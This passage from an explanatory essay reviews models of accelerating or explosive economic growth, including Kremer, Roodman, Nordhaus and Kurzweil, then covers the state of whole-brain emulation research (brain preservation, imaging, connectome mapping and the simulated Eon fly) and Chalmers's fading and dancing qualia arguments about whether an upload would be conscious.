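Here *P* is population, *c* is a constant, and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. This is almost exactly the 1960 formula. Kremer fitted a more general version to population estimates going back a million years. According to Roodman, Kremer found that the growth rate rose in proportion to *P*^1.22, so doubling the population more than doubled its growth rate. The data for this estimate ended in 1960, just before the worldwide fall in fertility.

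Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on extending a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. When Europeans reconnected them, the regions that had started with more land and people generally had more advanced technology. Four regions make a small sample, and they differed in their crops and animals. Still, the evidence supports his explanation of the past, which could be right even though the curve later stopped fitting.

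In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson fitted the same history with a few exponential growth modes instead of a hyperbola. The modes, for hunting, farming and industry, cover two million years of world output. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied output a few hundred times. Another speedup of that size would give an economy that doubles in weeks, as in his forecast for uploads. Hanson considered this only weak evidence, and three modes provide only two speedups from which to predict a third.

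### Roodman's explosion in 2047

Roodman fitted a model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model's growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power *B*, with random shocks to represent events such as epidemics. He estimated *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent. In the model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

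Infinite output is impossible, as Roodman says, so the tiny probability shows how strongly the equation forces an explosion. The date also fits poorly with recent growth. Without the shocks, the time left before the explosion equals 1/(*B* × the growth rate). An explosion 28 years after 2019 would require growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Actual growth of about 3 per cent would put the explosion near 2080.

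The same formula explains why these dates usually fall within a lifetime or so. If an economy grows at 2 to 4 per cent a year and *B* is between 0.5 and 1, the time left is 25 to 100 years. Roodman's 2047 is therefore only weak support for Kurzweil's 2045.

Roodman's better argument is that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of growth suggest. American output per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, and most economists expect this to continue. But Roodman points out that standard models produce steady growth only if economists assume that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate. When every input depends on output, growth tends to speed up or collapse. Most inputs started at 0.03117 in one of his simulations and 0.03107 in another. The first economy barely changed for a long time and then exploded, while the second never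 escaped poverty. He thinks output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or fall if economic activity ruins a vital resource.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for why growth accelerated for so long and has recently been steady. For 10,000 years, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Over the last 150 years, people have had fewer children as they have become richer, which broke the loop. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers to run AI workers. This is the main reason to think growth could accelerate again, and it depends on AI being able to do the work people do.

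Faster growth would also run into physical limits. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson calculates in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) that if use of non-renewable energy grows by 2 per cent a year, waste heat alone will warm the Earth by 3°C in about 280 years. At 20 per cent a year, the same warming would take about 30 years. Very fast growth could continue for long only if the economy used far less energy for each unit of output.

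### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), first circulated in 2015, the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looks for signs that a singularity is approaching. His model economy uses labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, and its growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If the elasticity is below 1, scarce labour limits growth, however cheap computers become. If it is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent, and capital produces more capital at an accelerating rate. Output then follows a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model of computing, but stays finite, so Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year.

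In Nordhaus's example, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year, the elasticity is 1.25, and the number of workers stays the same. Growth is moderate for about 70 years and then takes off. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their wages eventually rise by 200 per cent a year. Nordhaus tested for six signs of such an economy, mostly using American data that end around 2015.

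| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive; 80% by about 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
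| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Share rising slowly | Positive; over a century away |
| Productivity speeds up outside the computer industry | No broad speed-up | Negative |

The last test checks whether official statistics leave out a boom. If they missed improvements in the computers that businesses buy, those businesses would seem to be producing more from the same inputs. Nordhaus also asked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods whose prices were falling quickly. Across 89 categories since 1929, spending shifted slightly the other way, which reduced growth by about 0.1 per cent a year.

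Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near", and reached the same verdict in the version he published in an economics journal (Nordhaus 2021). His tests would detect a gradual approach but would be worse at detecting a sudden one, because the elasticity can change. AI that could do most office work would raise it, perhaps within a few years, and trends from before 2015 show no sign of that. A commenter in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objects that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of short-term data, but also faults Roodman for ignoring the tendency of slow periods to persist. The commenter estimates that allowing for this would delay the explosion in Roodman's model by at least 20 to 40 years.

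Labour's share of American business income has since fallen further, to a record low of about 54 per cent in 2025. Capital's share is still rising, but at Nordhaus's rate it would not reach 80 per cent until late in the century. Spending on AI data centres has probably strengthened his result for information capital too. But evidence that AI itself has raised productivity growth or capital's share of income "remains scarce", according to the economic modelling study *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026).

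*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models another route to runaway growth, in which economic activity generates data, the data makes machines more productive, and the machines generate more activity. Output can become infinite at a finite date even though each extra piece of data is worth less than the last. Unlike Nordhaus's model, this one does not require capital to replace labour easily from the start. It shows that such growth is mathematically possible, while Nordhaus tested whether anything like it has begun.

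### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil's own record goes back to the origin of life. In his account, the first cells took billions of years to develop, the animal body plans of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Major inventions such as the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and by 2001 comparable changes took only a few years. His 2005 book takes such milestones from 15 lists and plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

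Such a line can come from the way people choose milestones. Suppose a historian remembers recent events in more detail and picks events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and so on. Each gap is then half the age of the earlier event, so the points fall on a straight line. A historian in the year 1500 with the same habit would also have found that change was accelerating towards his own time. Using 15 lists does not remove this bias, because all their compilers lived in the same era.

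Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, had collected many of these lists for a 2002 paper. In a 2006 review of Kurzweil's book, he objected that the lists overlapped and that some of the dates were uncertain, which made them much weaker evidence than 15 independent sources would be. He also argued that an S-curve fitted the milestones as well as an exponential did. On his S-curve, change was near its fastest around the end of the 20th century, and later milestones would come further apart. The two curves make opposite predictions, but testing them requires deciding what counts as a milestone. Large language models are an obvious candidate, but the result could depend on whether smartphones and gene editing also count.

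The criticism applies to the chart more than to the idea of acceleration. Population and output can be estimated without choosing milestones, and both grew much faster after 1800 than in any earlier period.

### Productivity since 2001

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected the economy's underlying growth rate to keep doubling about every decade, a claim that is easier to check. He wrote that the trends behind productivity growth were "just beginning this explosive phase". American output per hour had grown by 1.6 per cent a year until 1994 and 2.4 per cent after that, and in one quarter of 2000 it grew at an annual rate of 5.3 per cent.

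From a starting rate of 3.5 per cent, which Kurzweil considered too low a limit on growth in 2000, that would mean growth of 7 per cent in 2010, 14 per cent in 2020 and 21 per cent in 2026. The United States would now be past Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, but its actual growth since 2000 has averaged a little over 2 per cent a year.

Output per hour did grow quickly at first, by about 2.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007. Growth then slowed to about 1.5 per cent a year until 2019, and has since been around 2 per cent. In the third quarter of 2025, output per hour again grew at an annual rate of about 5 per cent, but single quarters vary too much to show a trend.

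Kurzweil argued that official statistics understated growth by at least one percentage point a year because they missed improvements in quality. He may have been right, but adding a point to every year would raise growth before 2001 as well as after it, so it would not turn steady growth into acceleration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that he is reluctant to turn his ideas on productivity into forecasts of economic growth, which makes the 2001 essay unusually useful.

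### What a broken curve proves

The 1960 formula matched nearly two thousand years of population estimates and then more than three decades of new data. Few economic forecasts have done as well, yet it then failed completely within a decade. Even a long, good fit is therefore weak evidence that a trend will continue. The evidence is stronger if someone can explain what drives the trend and show that the cause is still at work.

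But the failure does not rule out another acceleration in growth. It happened because people stopped having more children as their incomes rose, and the supply of AI workers does not depend on people having children. Someone who predicts an explosion from AI needs to show that more output leads to more AI workers, and that more AI workers lead to more output. We cannot learn whether either is true from failed population forecasts or from Moore's law.

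Steady growth does not rule out a later change either. A forecaster in 1700 who assumed that growth would continue at its current rate would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by 1 or 2 per cent a year for two centuries, so that rate is a sensible starting point for a forecast. But nobody can fully explain why growth has been so steady, so forecasters cannot be sure what would end it.

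## Can a brain be scanned and run on a computer?

Mind uploading doesn't require explosive economic growth, but it does require copying a brain into a computer, and nobody has yet done that faithfully for any animal, even a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem. Even so, better tools have cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from about $16,500 in today's money for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

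Sandberg and Bostrom argued, as Hanson did, that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. The engineers would need only a database of its parts and the rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, but nobody yet knows which parts and rules matter.

### How much detail a copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be simulated, from a diagram of brain regions down to quantum physics. Coarser models need less data and computing power, but building them requires a better understanding of what the brain is doing. Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap expected that emulating a brain would require a level of detail near the middle of the list.

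The simplest of these middle options is a spiking model, which records how neurons connect, how strongly, and when each one fires. A more detailed electrical model adds the currents along each neuron's branches and the ion channels, tiny gates in the cell's surface that control those currents. A chemical model also tracks the concentrations of substances inside the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ calculations per second with the spiking model, 10²² with the electrical model and 10²⁵ with the chemical model, which is ten million times as many as the spiking model needs.

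There may be no single level of detail at which a brain simulation works. An emulator of an old computer can ignore the currents in the computer's chips only because engineers designed the chips so that small electrical variations would not change the ones and zeros. Nobody designed neurons that way. If a stray molecule can sometimes change what a neuron does, and the change matters to the rest of the brain, a model that leaves out molecules will go wrong. Researchers can learn which omissions matter only by building models of small animals.

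### Preserving the tissue

A brain starts to decay within minutes of losing its blood supply, so a laboratory has to preserve it quickly. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described a method for whole brains called aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. They pumped glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels to lock proteins in place by bonding them together. They then added a high concentration of antifreeze, so that the brain could cool to about −135°C and turn glassy without forming ice. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity that ran a competition for such methods, awarded McIntyre and Fahy prizes for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, after electron microscope images showed well-preserved synapses.

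The fixative kills every cell, so the method could serve only for scanning. McIntyre co-founded the company Nectome to develop it, and in 2018 Nectome was taking refundable $10,000 deposits for places on a waiting list. After the publicity, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended a research contract with the company. Its Media Lab said that neuroscientists did not yet know whether any method could preserve all the kinds of molecules involved in memory.

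Preserving a brain in time is harder with people than with laboratory animals. Once the heart stops, small blood vessels begin to clog, and fixative can't reach the tissue they supply. Someone who dies unexpectedly at home would probably be preserved badly. Nectome has since tested the method on pigs under conditions meant to resemble a medically assisted death, with fixation starting minutes after the heart stops.

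Other researchers are trying to preserve tissue without killing it. Alexander German and colleagues at the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg cooled slices of mouse hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, into a glassy state and rewarmed them. Neurons could fire again, and synapses could again strengthen with use, which suggests that the molecular machinery of learning survives. The slices were a fraction of a millimetre thick and cool far more evenly than a whole human brain would, so the result is little evidence of whether a human brain would survive the same process.

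Preservation destroys the brain's electrical activity, but that loss may matter less than it seems. During some heart operations, surgeons cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients wake with their memories, so long-term memories must depend on something more durable. Molecules are a greater concern, because fixation washes out many small ones and standard microscope images do not identify most of the rest.

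Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists about memory and brain emulation in a survey published in 2025. About 70 per cent agreed that the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections are the main basis of long-term memory. But the median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that anyone could, even in theory, make a successful emulation from a preserved brain's structure. The median forecasts for an actual emulation were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human.

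### Imaging it

The thinnest nerve fibres are less than a tenth of a micrometre wide, so a microscope must show details of ten or twenty nanometres to follow them. Laboratories usually stain the tissue with heavy metals, slice it, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. At a spacing of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵ points

At two bytes per point, that makes 2,000 terabytes. Multiplying by volume gives the totals for whole nervous systems.

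| Nervous system | Neurons | Volume (mm³) | Image data (terabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm | 300 | 0.002–0.006 | 4–12 |
| Fruit fly (brain only) | 139,255 | 0.04 | 80 |
| Mouse (brain only) | 70 million | 500 | 1 million |
| Human (brain only) | 86 billion | 1.2 million | 2.4 billion |

(The worm's volume is that of its whole body, since its neurons run throughout it.)

Real samples give similar figures. In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published images of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. The images took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.6 billion terabytes.

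Storage is probably the easiest problem to solve. Zanichelli and colleagues cite software that compresses such images up to 128-fold without harming later analysis. At that maximum, 2.4 billion terabytes would shrink to about 19 million, which would cost under $300 million to store at $15 a terabyte.

The microscopes are a bigger obstacle. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, that the imaging needed to map a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume. At the same speed and price, imaging one in five years would take 48,000 microscopes and cost roughly $500–700 billion.

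Expansion microscopy might make this cheaper. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells, pulling its structures far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. They can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. In 2025 Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues enlarged mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about nine months to image a cubic millimetre and 370 years to image a mouse brain. This is still slower than the Wellcome plan, which would take 100 microscope-years, but light microscopes cost far less and are easier to run in large numbers.

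### Tracing the neurons

Each neuron then has to be followed from slice to slice. For the worm's wiring diagram, published in 1986, researchers traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens, in a project that took 15 years. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct the places where it has cut one neuron in two or joined two together.

In 2018 researchers needed an average of 11 hours to trace each neuron in the fruit fly's brain. By 2024 the FlyWire project, led from Princeton, had mapped all 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses in a female fly's brain. The corrections took about 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron.

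In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a larger map in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the most neurons in any complete map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. The work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. That is again about half an hour per neuron, so the labour needed per neuron has not clearly kept falling as it did between the 2018 and 2024 efforts, although the teams may have counted their hours differently.

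Mammalian brains are much harder to map. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but is only 0.2 per cent of the brain. By January 2025 people had corrected the tracing of axons for about 1,700 neurons, or a little over 1 per cent. In the human sample, experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron, and the original release included 104 corrected cells. Correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain at that speed would take about 150 million person-years.

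No one would attempt this by hand, so the cost of a human map depends mainly on how well software can replace people. The Wellcome Trust estimated that corrections for a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the total cost of mapping will approach $1 per neuron by 2030. It uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse, or about $14 per neuron, and $100 billion for a human, or about $1.16 per neuron.

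Better tracing software could plausibly bring the cost most of the way down to the mouse figure. Recent programs have cut some error rates by a factor of ten or more, and Zanichelli and colleagues think corrections for a cubic millimetre now cost about as much as the imaging. The human figure is harder to reach. Even if software made every correction for free, imaging at the Wellcome price would cost $6–8 per neuron, so microscopy would also have to become several times cheaper.

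The research organisation E11 Bio makes tracing easier by labelling neurons before imaging them. It uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 proteins, which works like a barcode. If a fibre disappears in a damaged slice and reappears further on, the software can match the two ends. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But the viruses have to infect the neurons while the animal is alive, so a person would need to have their brain genetically altered before death to benefit.

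### What the connections do

A complete map shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of what happens when a signal arrives. In MIRI's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), Koene, a neuroscientist, objected that the 2008 roadmap dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not explain how to work out what each part does, which engineers call system identification. Engineers normally do this by feeding a component known inputs and recording its outputs, which is impossible with a dead neuron.

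The worm *C. elegans* shows why a wiring diagram isn't enough to simulate a brain. Scientists have had the worm's wiring for forty years, and any laptop could run a model of its roughly 300 neurons, 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. But the voltages of most of its neurons rise and fall smoothly rather than in all-or-nothing spikes, and these changes depend on ion channels that researchers have measured in only a few cells.

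Worm neurons also signal outside their synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Because of this drifting, the signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

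Attempts to model the worm have had limited success. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl, but its body sent no sensory signals back to its nervous system. BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, added this feedback, and its worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant much as a real one does. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, and its designers adjusted the connection strengths until the model's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

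Quilee Simeon and colleagues instead used machine learning to train networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling any biology. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

Many different combinations of settings can make a model produce nearly the same activity, so adjusting a model until it matches recordings doesn't show that its settings are right. A model with the wrong settings may fail as soon as the animal does something new. Experimenters can narrow the options by interfering with living neurons, as Randi's team did. Testing every pair of neurons in the fly would take about 20 billion tests, but only about 0.01 per cent of pairs connect directly. Dean Pospisil and colleagues suggest testing only those, about two million.

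Nobody can run such experiments throughout a living human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in one will never be possible, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes sample only tiny areas. Uploading would probably require scientists to learn from animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, and then apply what they learn to a scanned human brain.

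The MICrONS team collected the data this needs. Before slicing the tissue, they recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons over 14 sessions while it watched videos. Comparing the recordings with the wiring showed that neurons with similar responses connect to each other more often than their positions alone would explain. The next step is a vertebrate's whole brain. Researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish, probably 70 to 80 per cent of its brain, and are now mapping the same fish's wiring.

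Finding general rules for how neurons behave is easier than recovering a particular mind. A rule that predicted most neurons' behaviour fairly well would be a great achievement, and it could support a model that sees and moves like a typical mouse. But someone's memory of a childhood holiday may depend on small differences between synapses that such a rule treats as noise. Nobody knows how accurate the rule would have to be to reproduce a particular person's mind.

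### Running the model

The best evidence that wiring can take a model a long way comes from the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the FlyWire map. They treated each neuron as a leaky container, whose voltage rises with incoming signals, drains away over time, and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. The effect of one neuron on another is

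*w* = *s* × *n* × *W*

Here *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons, and *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites its targets or −1 if it inhibits them. Software inferred *s* from the images. *W* is the strength of a single synapse, which the researchers kept the same everywhere and which was the only number they had to fit. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron for feeding fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

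The team then compared the model with experiments on real flies, switching neurons on and off in both to see which responded to tastes and which were needed for feeding or cleaning the antennae. The model's predictions were correct in 91 per cent of 164 cases. This was surprising because the model gives every neuron the same electrical properties and leaves out gap junctions. But the tests covered only two well-studied circuits, in which a strong signal leads to a known behaviour. The simulated neurons are also silent unless something stimulates them, whereas a living fly's brain is always active.

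Larger simulations exist, but they are based on much less data about wiring. Dueweke (2025) of the Allen Institute, an American brain research centre, reports that in November 2025 a team used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a mouse's cortex at that scale, so the model's wiring could not have been traced from a real mouse. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, whose founder also launched the Human Brain Project by promising a simulated human brain, had a similar problem. To model 4.2 million rat neurons, it placed the cells by computer, connected those whose branches came close together, and then removed connections until their density looked realistic.

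Chinese researchers have simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on more than 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Its wiring came from medical scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, so it matches a human brain in size but does not reproduce any particular person's connections.

Computing power for simple models is therefore no longer far out of reach. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron needs 0.3–4 million calculations per second and 15–30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, a whole brain comes to

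86 billion × 0.3–4 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second

and between 1.3 and 2.6 million gigabytes of memory. The lower figure for speed is close to Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶. One of the largest AI chips of 2025 holds 288 gigabytes, so the memory alone would take 4,500 to 9,000 of them. AI companies run data centres many times that size. The chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough to keep up, which is already the main limit for models of mammal brains. An electrical or chemical model would need far more, and the estimate covers neither.

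### Giving it a body

A brain without a body receives no signals, and the signals it sends have no effect. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Headlines soon described the fly as uploaded.

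Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest and explains how the parts fit together. The company combined Shiu's 2024 brain model, another group's model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that a laboratory in Lausanne built from X-ray scans. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the software activates the taste neurons in the brain model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, the software reads the activity of a few output neurons, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

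The wiring map accounts for only part of the behaviour. Dust on the antennae activates touch neurons, which activate grooming neurons through the mapped connections. But the leg movements come from separate programs, trained beforehand to imitate real flies. The brain model's output controls when those programs make the fly turn, speed up or groom. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from brain to body, and Eon used a handful. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body, and admit that some of the choices were arbitrary. Eon also connected the visual system, but it had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

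Eon's fly cannot learn either, because the strengths of its synapses never change. A real fly that receives a shock along with a smell will later avoid that smell, but the simulated fly would react the same way every time. It also never gets hungry or tired. These gaps may be tolerable in insect experiments, but a human emulation with fixed synapse strengths would never form a new long-term memory. To fix this, researchers would need to know the rules by which each type of synapse changes, and a still image of the brain does not show them.

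Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) puts the accuracy of the simulated fly's behaviour at 91 per cent. That figure comes from the tests of Shiu's model, which had no body. Eon has not published a comparable score for the complete simulated fly.

The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes a reply that Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues released two weeks after the video. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and used machine learning to train the link between them. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. If a worm's wiring can do this, realistic walking is poor evidence that a model has captured a fly's brain. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said that a random network might do as well in Eon's fly. Shiu, who now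 works for Eon, agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Brunton's criticism applies most strongly to the walking. The links from sugar to feeding and from dust to grooming came from the mapped wiring, and Shiu's team had tested them against living flies. A good control would be to run the simulation with the fly's wiring shuffled. If the simulated fly still found the food, groomed and ate at the right moments, the map would not be contributing to that behavior.

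The newest maps should let modellers connect brain and body better. FlyWire stops at the neck, but most of the neurons that control a fly's legs lie in the nerve cord below it. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, the Harvard neurobiologist Rachel Wilson compares the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat". In June 2026 her international team published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, and the male map also covers both. Modellers could now try replacing Eon's trained walking programs with the fly's own circuits, but they would still have to work out how strongly each motor neuron pulls on its muscle.

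### Checking it against the original

Researchers have not agreed on a test that an emulation must pass. Predicting recorded brain activity is not enough, because a network with no biology built in can do it for a while, as Simeon's did with the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues want models to be tested in several ways at once, including on behaviour in a body and on the effects of silencing or stimulating particular neurons. Silencing and stimulation are the most demanding tests, because a model that produces the right output through the wrong mechanism is likely to fail when someone changes its parts.

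Even a perfect emulation would not keep doing exactly what the original does. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a system of only three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until the two versions behave differently. Living brains are also noisy, and the same person would not act identically if a day could be repeated. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a looser standard, that the emulation's behaviour should fall within the range the original might have shown. For a fly, researchers can measure that range by watching many flies of the same strain and repeating each test.

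An emulation of a person would be harder to check. Destructive scanning would leave no original to compare it with, and no recording of most of the brain's neurons would exist from before death. Testers could have friends and relatives question the emulation, or ask it about memories the person had written down and sealed before the scan. Correct answers about the sealed memories would be strong evidence that the scan had captured some real memories, but much weaker evidence that it had captured the unwritten ones or that the emulation was conscious.

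## Is a human being reducible to information?

Even if engineers solve all these problems, and an emulation correctly answers the questions that the dead person sealed before the scan, the emulation might still feel nothing. Philosophers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. Chalmers thinks that without consciousness an upload would have at best "a sort of zombified existence".

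The optimists' answer is patternism, the name for Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern that could continue in another material. Whether a copy of the pattern would be the same person is a separate question, because the copy could be fully conscious and still be someone else. The argument that it would be conscious has three premises:

1. The mind is what the brain does.
2. What the brain does, when it produces a mind, is computation.
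3. The same computation can run on any suitable material.

Most scientists accept that the mind depends on the brain, because strokes, drugs and anaesthetics change it or stop it. The claim that the mind is a computation goes much further, since organs can do things that programs cannot, such as pumping blood. The claim draws on early work in computing and on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes people wince and want it to stop. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) begins its history of the idea in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that networks of simplified neurons could work out any finite logical expression. Their proof shows that neurons could compute, but real neurons may do other things that matter to the mind.

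Substrate independence is the claim that the material makes no difference. Computer programs are substrate independent, since the same program runs on chips of very different designs. The best-known argument that conscious minds are too is a thought experiment about brain surgery.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on signals from outside. It does not include what the parts are made of.

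He begins by assuming that this is false. He imagines a robot whose silicon chips match his own neurons one for one, so that it behaves exactly as he does but feels nothing because silicon is the wrong material. He then imagines a series of beings between himself and the robot. In the first, a surgeon has replaced a single neuron with a chip that receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and exchange digital signals directly. The replacements continue until no neurons are left.

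Every being in the series behaves the same way. At a basketball game, each one admires the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise. Chalmers has vivid experiences and the robot has none, so the experiences must either vanish at some point in the series or fade gradually along it.

If conscious experience vanished suddenly while chips replaced a patient's neurons one by one, a single neuron among 86 billion would make the difference between a full inner life and none. A surgeon could then turn the patient's whole experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers considers this very unlikely, since no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump and any particular point for it would be arbitrary.

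If the patient's experiences fade, there must be someone like Joe, who is halfway along. Joe says that the uniforms are bright red but sees only pale pink, and he complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. His parts work just as Chalmers's do, so he believes what he says. He is wide awake and rational, yet wrong about almost everything he feels. Ordinarily, when people's experience fades, as when they fall asleep, their abilities fade too. Chalmers concludes that the patient's experiences most probably do not fade at all, which would make the robot conscious.

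A silicon mind might still have different experiences, such as blue where people see red. Chalmers answers this with a thought experiment he calls dancing qualia, in which a surgeon replaces a brain with chips 10 per cent at a time. Red cannot turn into blue in ten steps that are all too small to notice, so the experiences at two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. The surgeon builds the chips that make up the difference between those stages, installs them beside the matching neurons, and adds a switch that puts either set in control. Flipping the switch changes the patient's experience of an apple from red to blue, and flipping it again changes it back. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the patient can't notice the change, even while staring at the apple.

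Chalmers lists some gaps in this argument. It does not rule out tiny shifts between neighbouring shades, or changes at the edge of vision, outside attention. It also doesn't cover differences in speed, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain cannot take over part of the brain's work. This could matter for early uploads, since the largest brain simulations run many times slower than a real brain. Chalmers replies that the surgeon could perform the same experiment on a slowed-down brain, and that it would be odd if speed alone changed the colours a person experiences.

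The dancing argument has a further weakness, because people notice a change by comparing what they see with what they remember. If the new chips also affect how a remembered colour looks, the remembered apple turns blue too, and the patient finds no difference. Chalmers once thought the dancing argument was the stronger of the two, but according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), he has since changed his mind.

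### Ways to resist the argument

The American philosopher John Searle told the same story with a different ending. The patient goes blind as the chips go in, tries to cry out, and hears his own voice calmly reporting that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies, convincingly, that the remaining neurons fire exactly as they did before and the chips do only what the missing neurons did, so nothing in the brain could be the patient's horror. Accepting Searle's ending means believing that thoughts can change while everything in the brain carries on as before.

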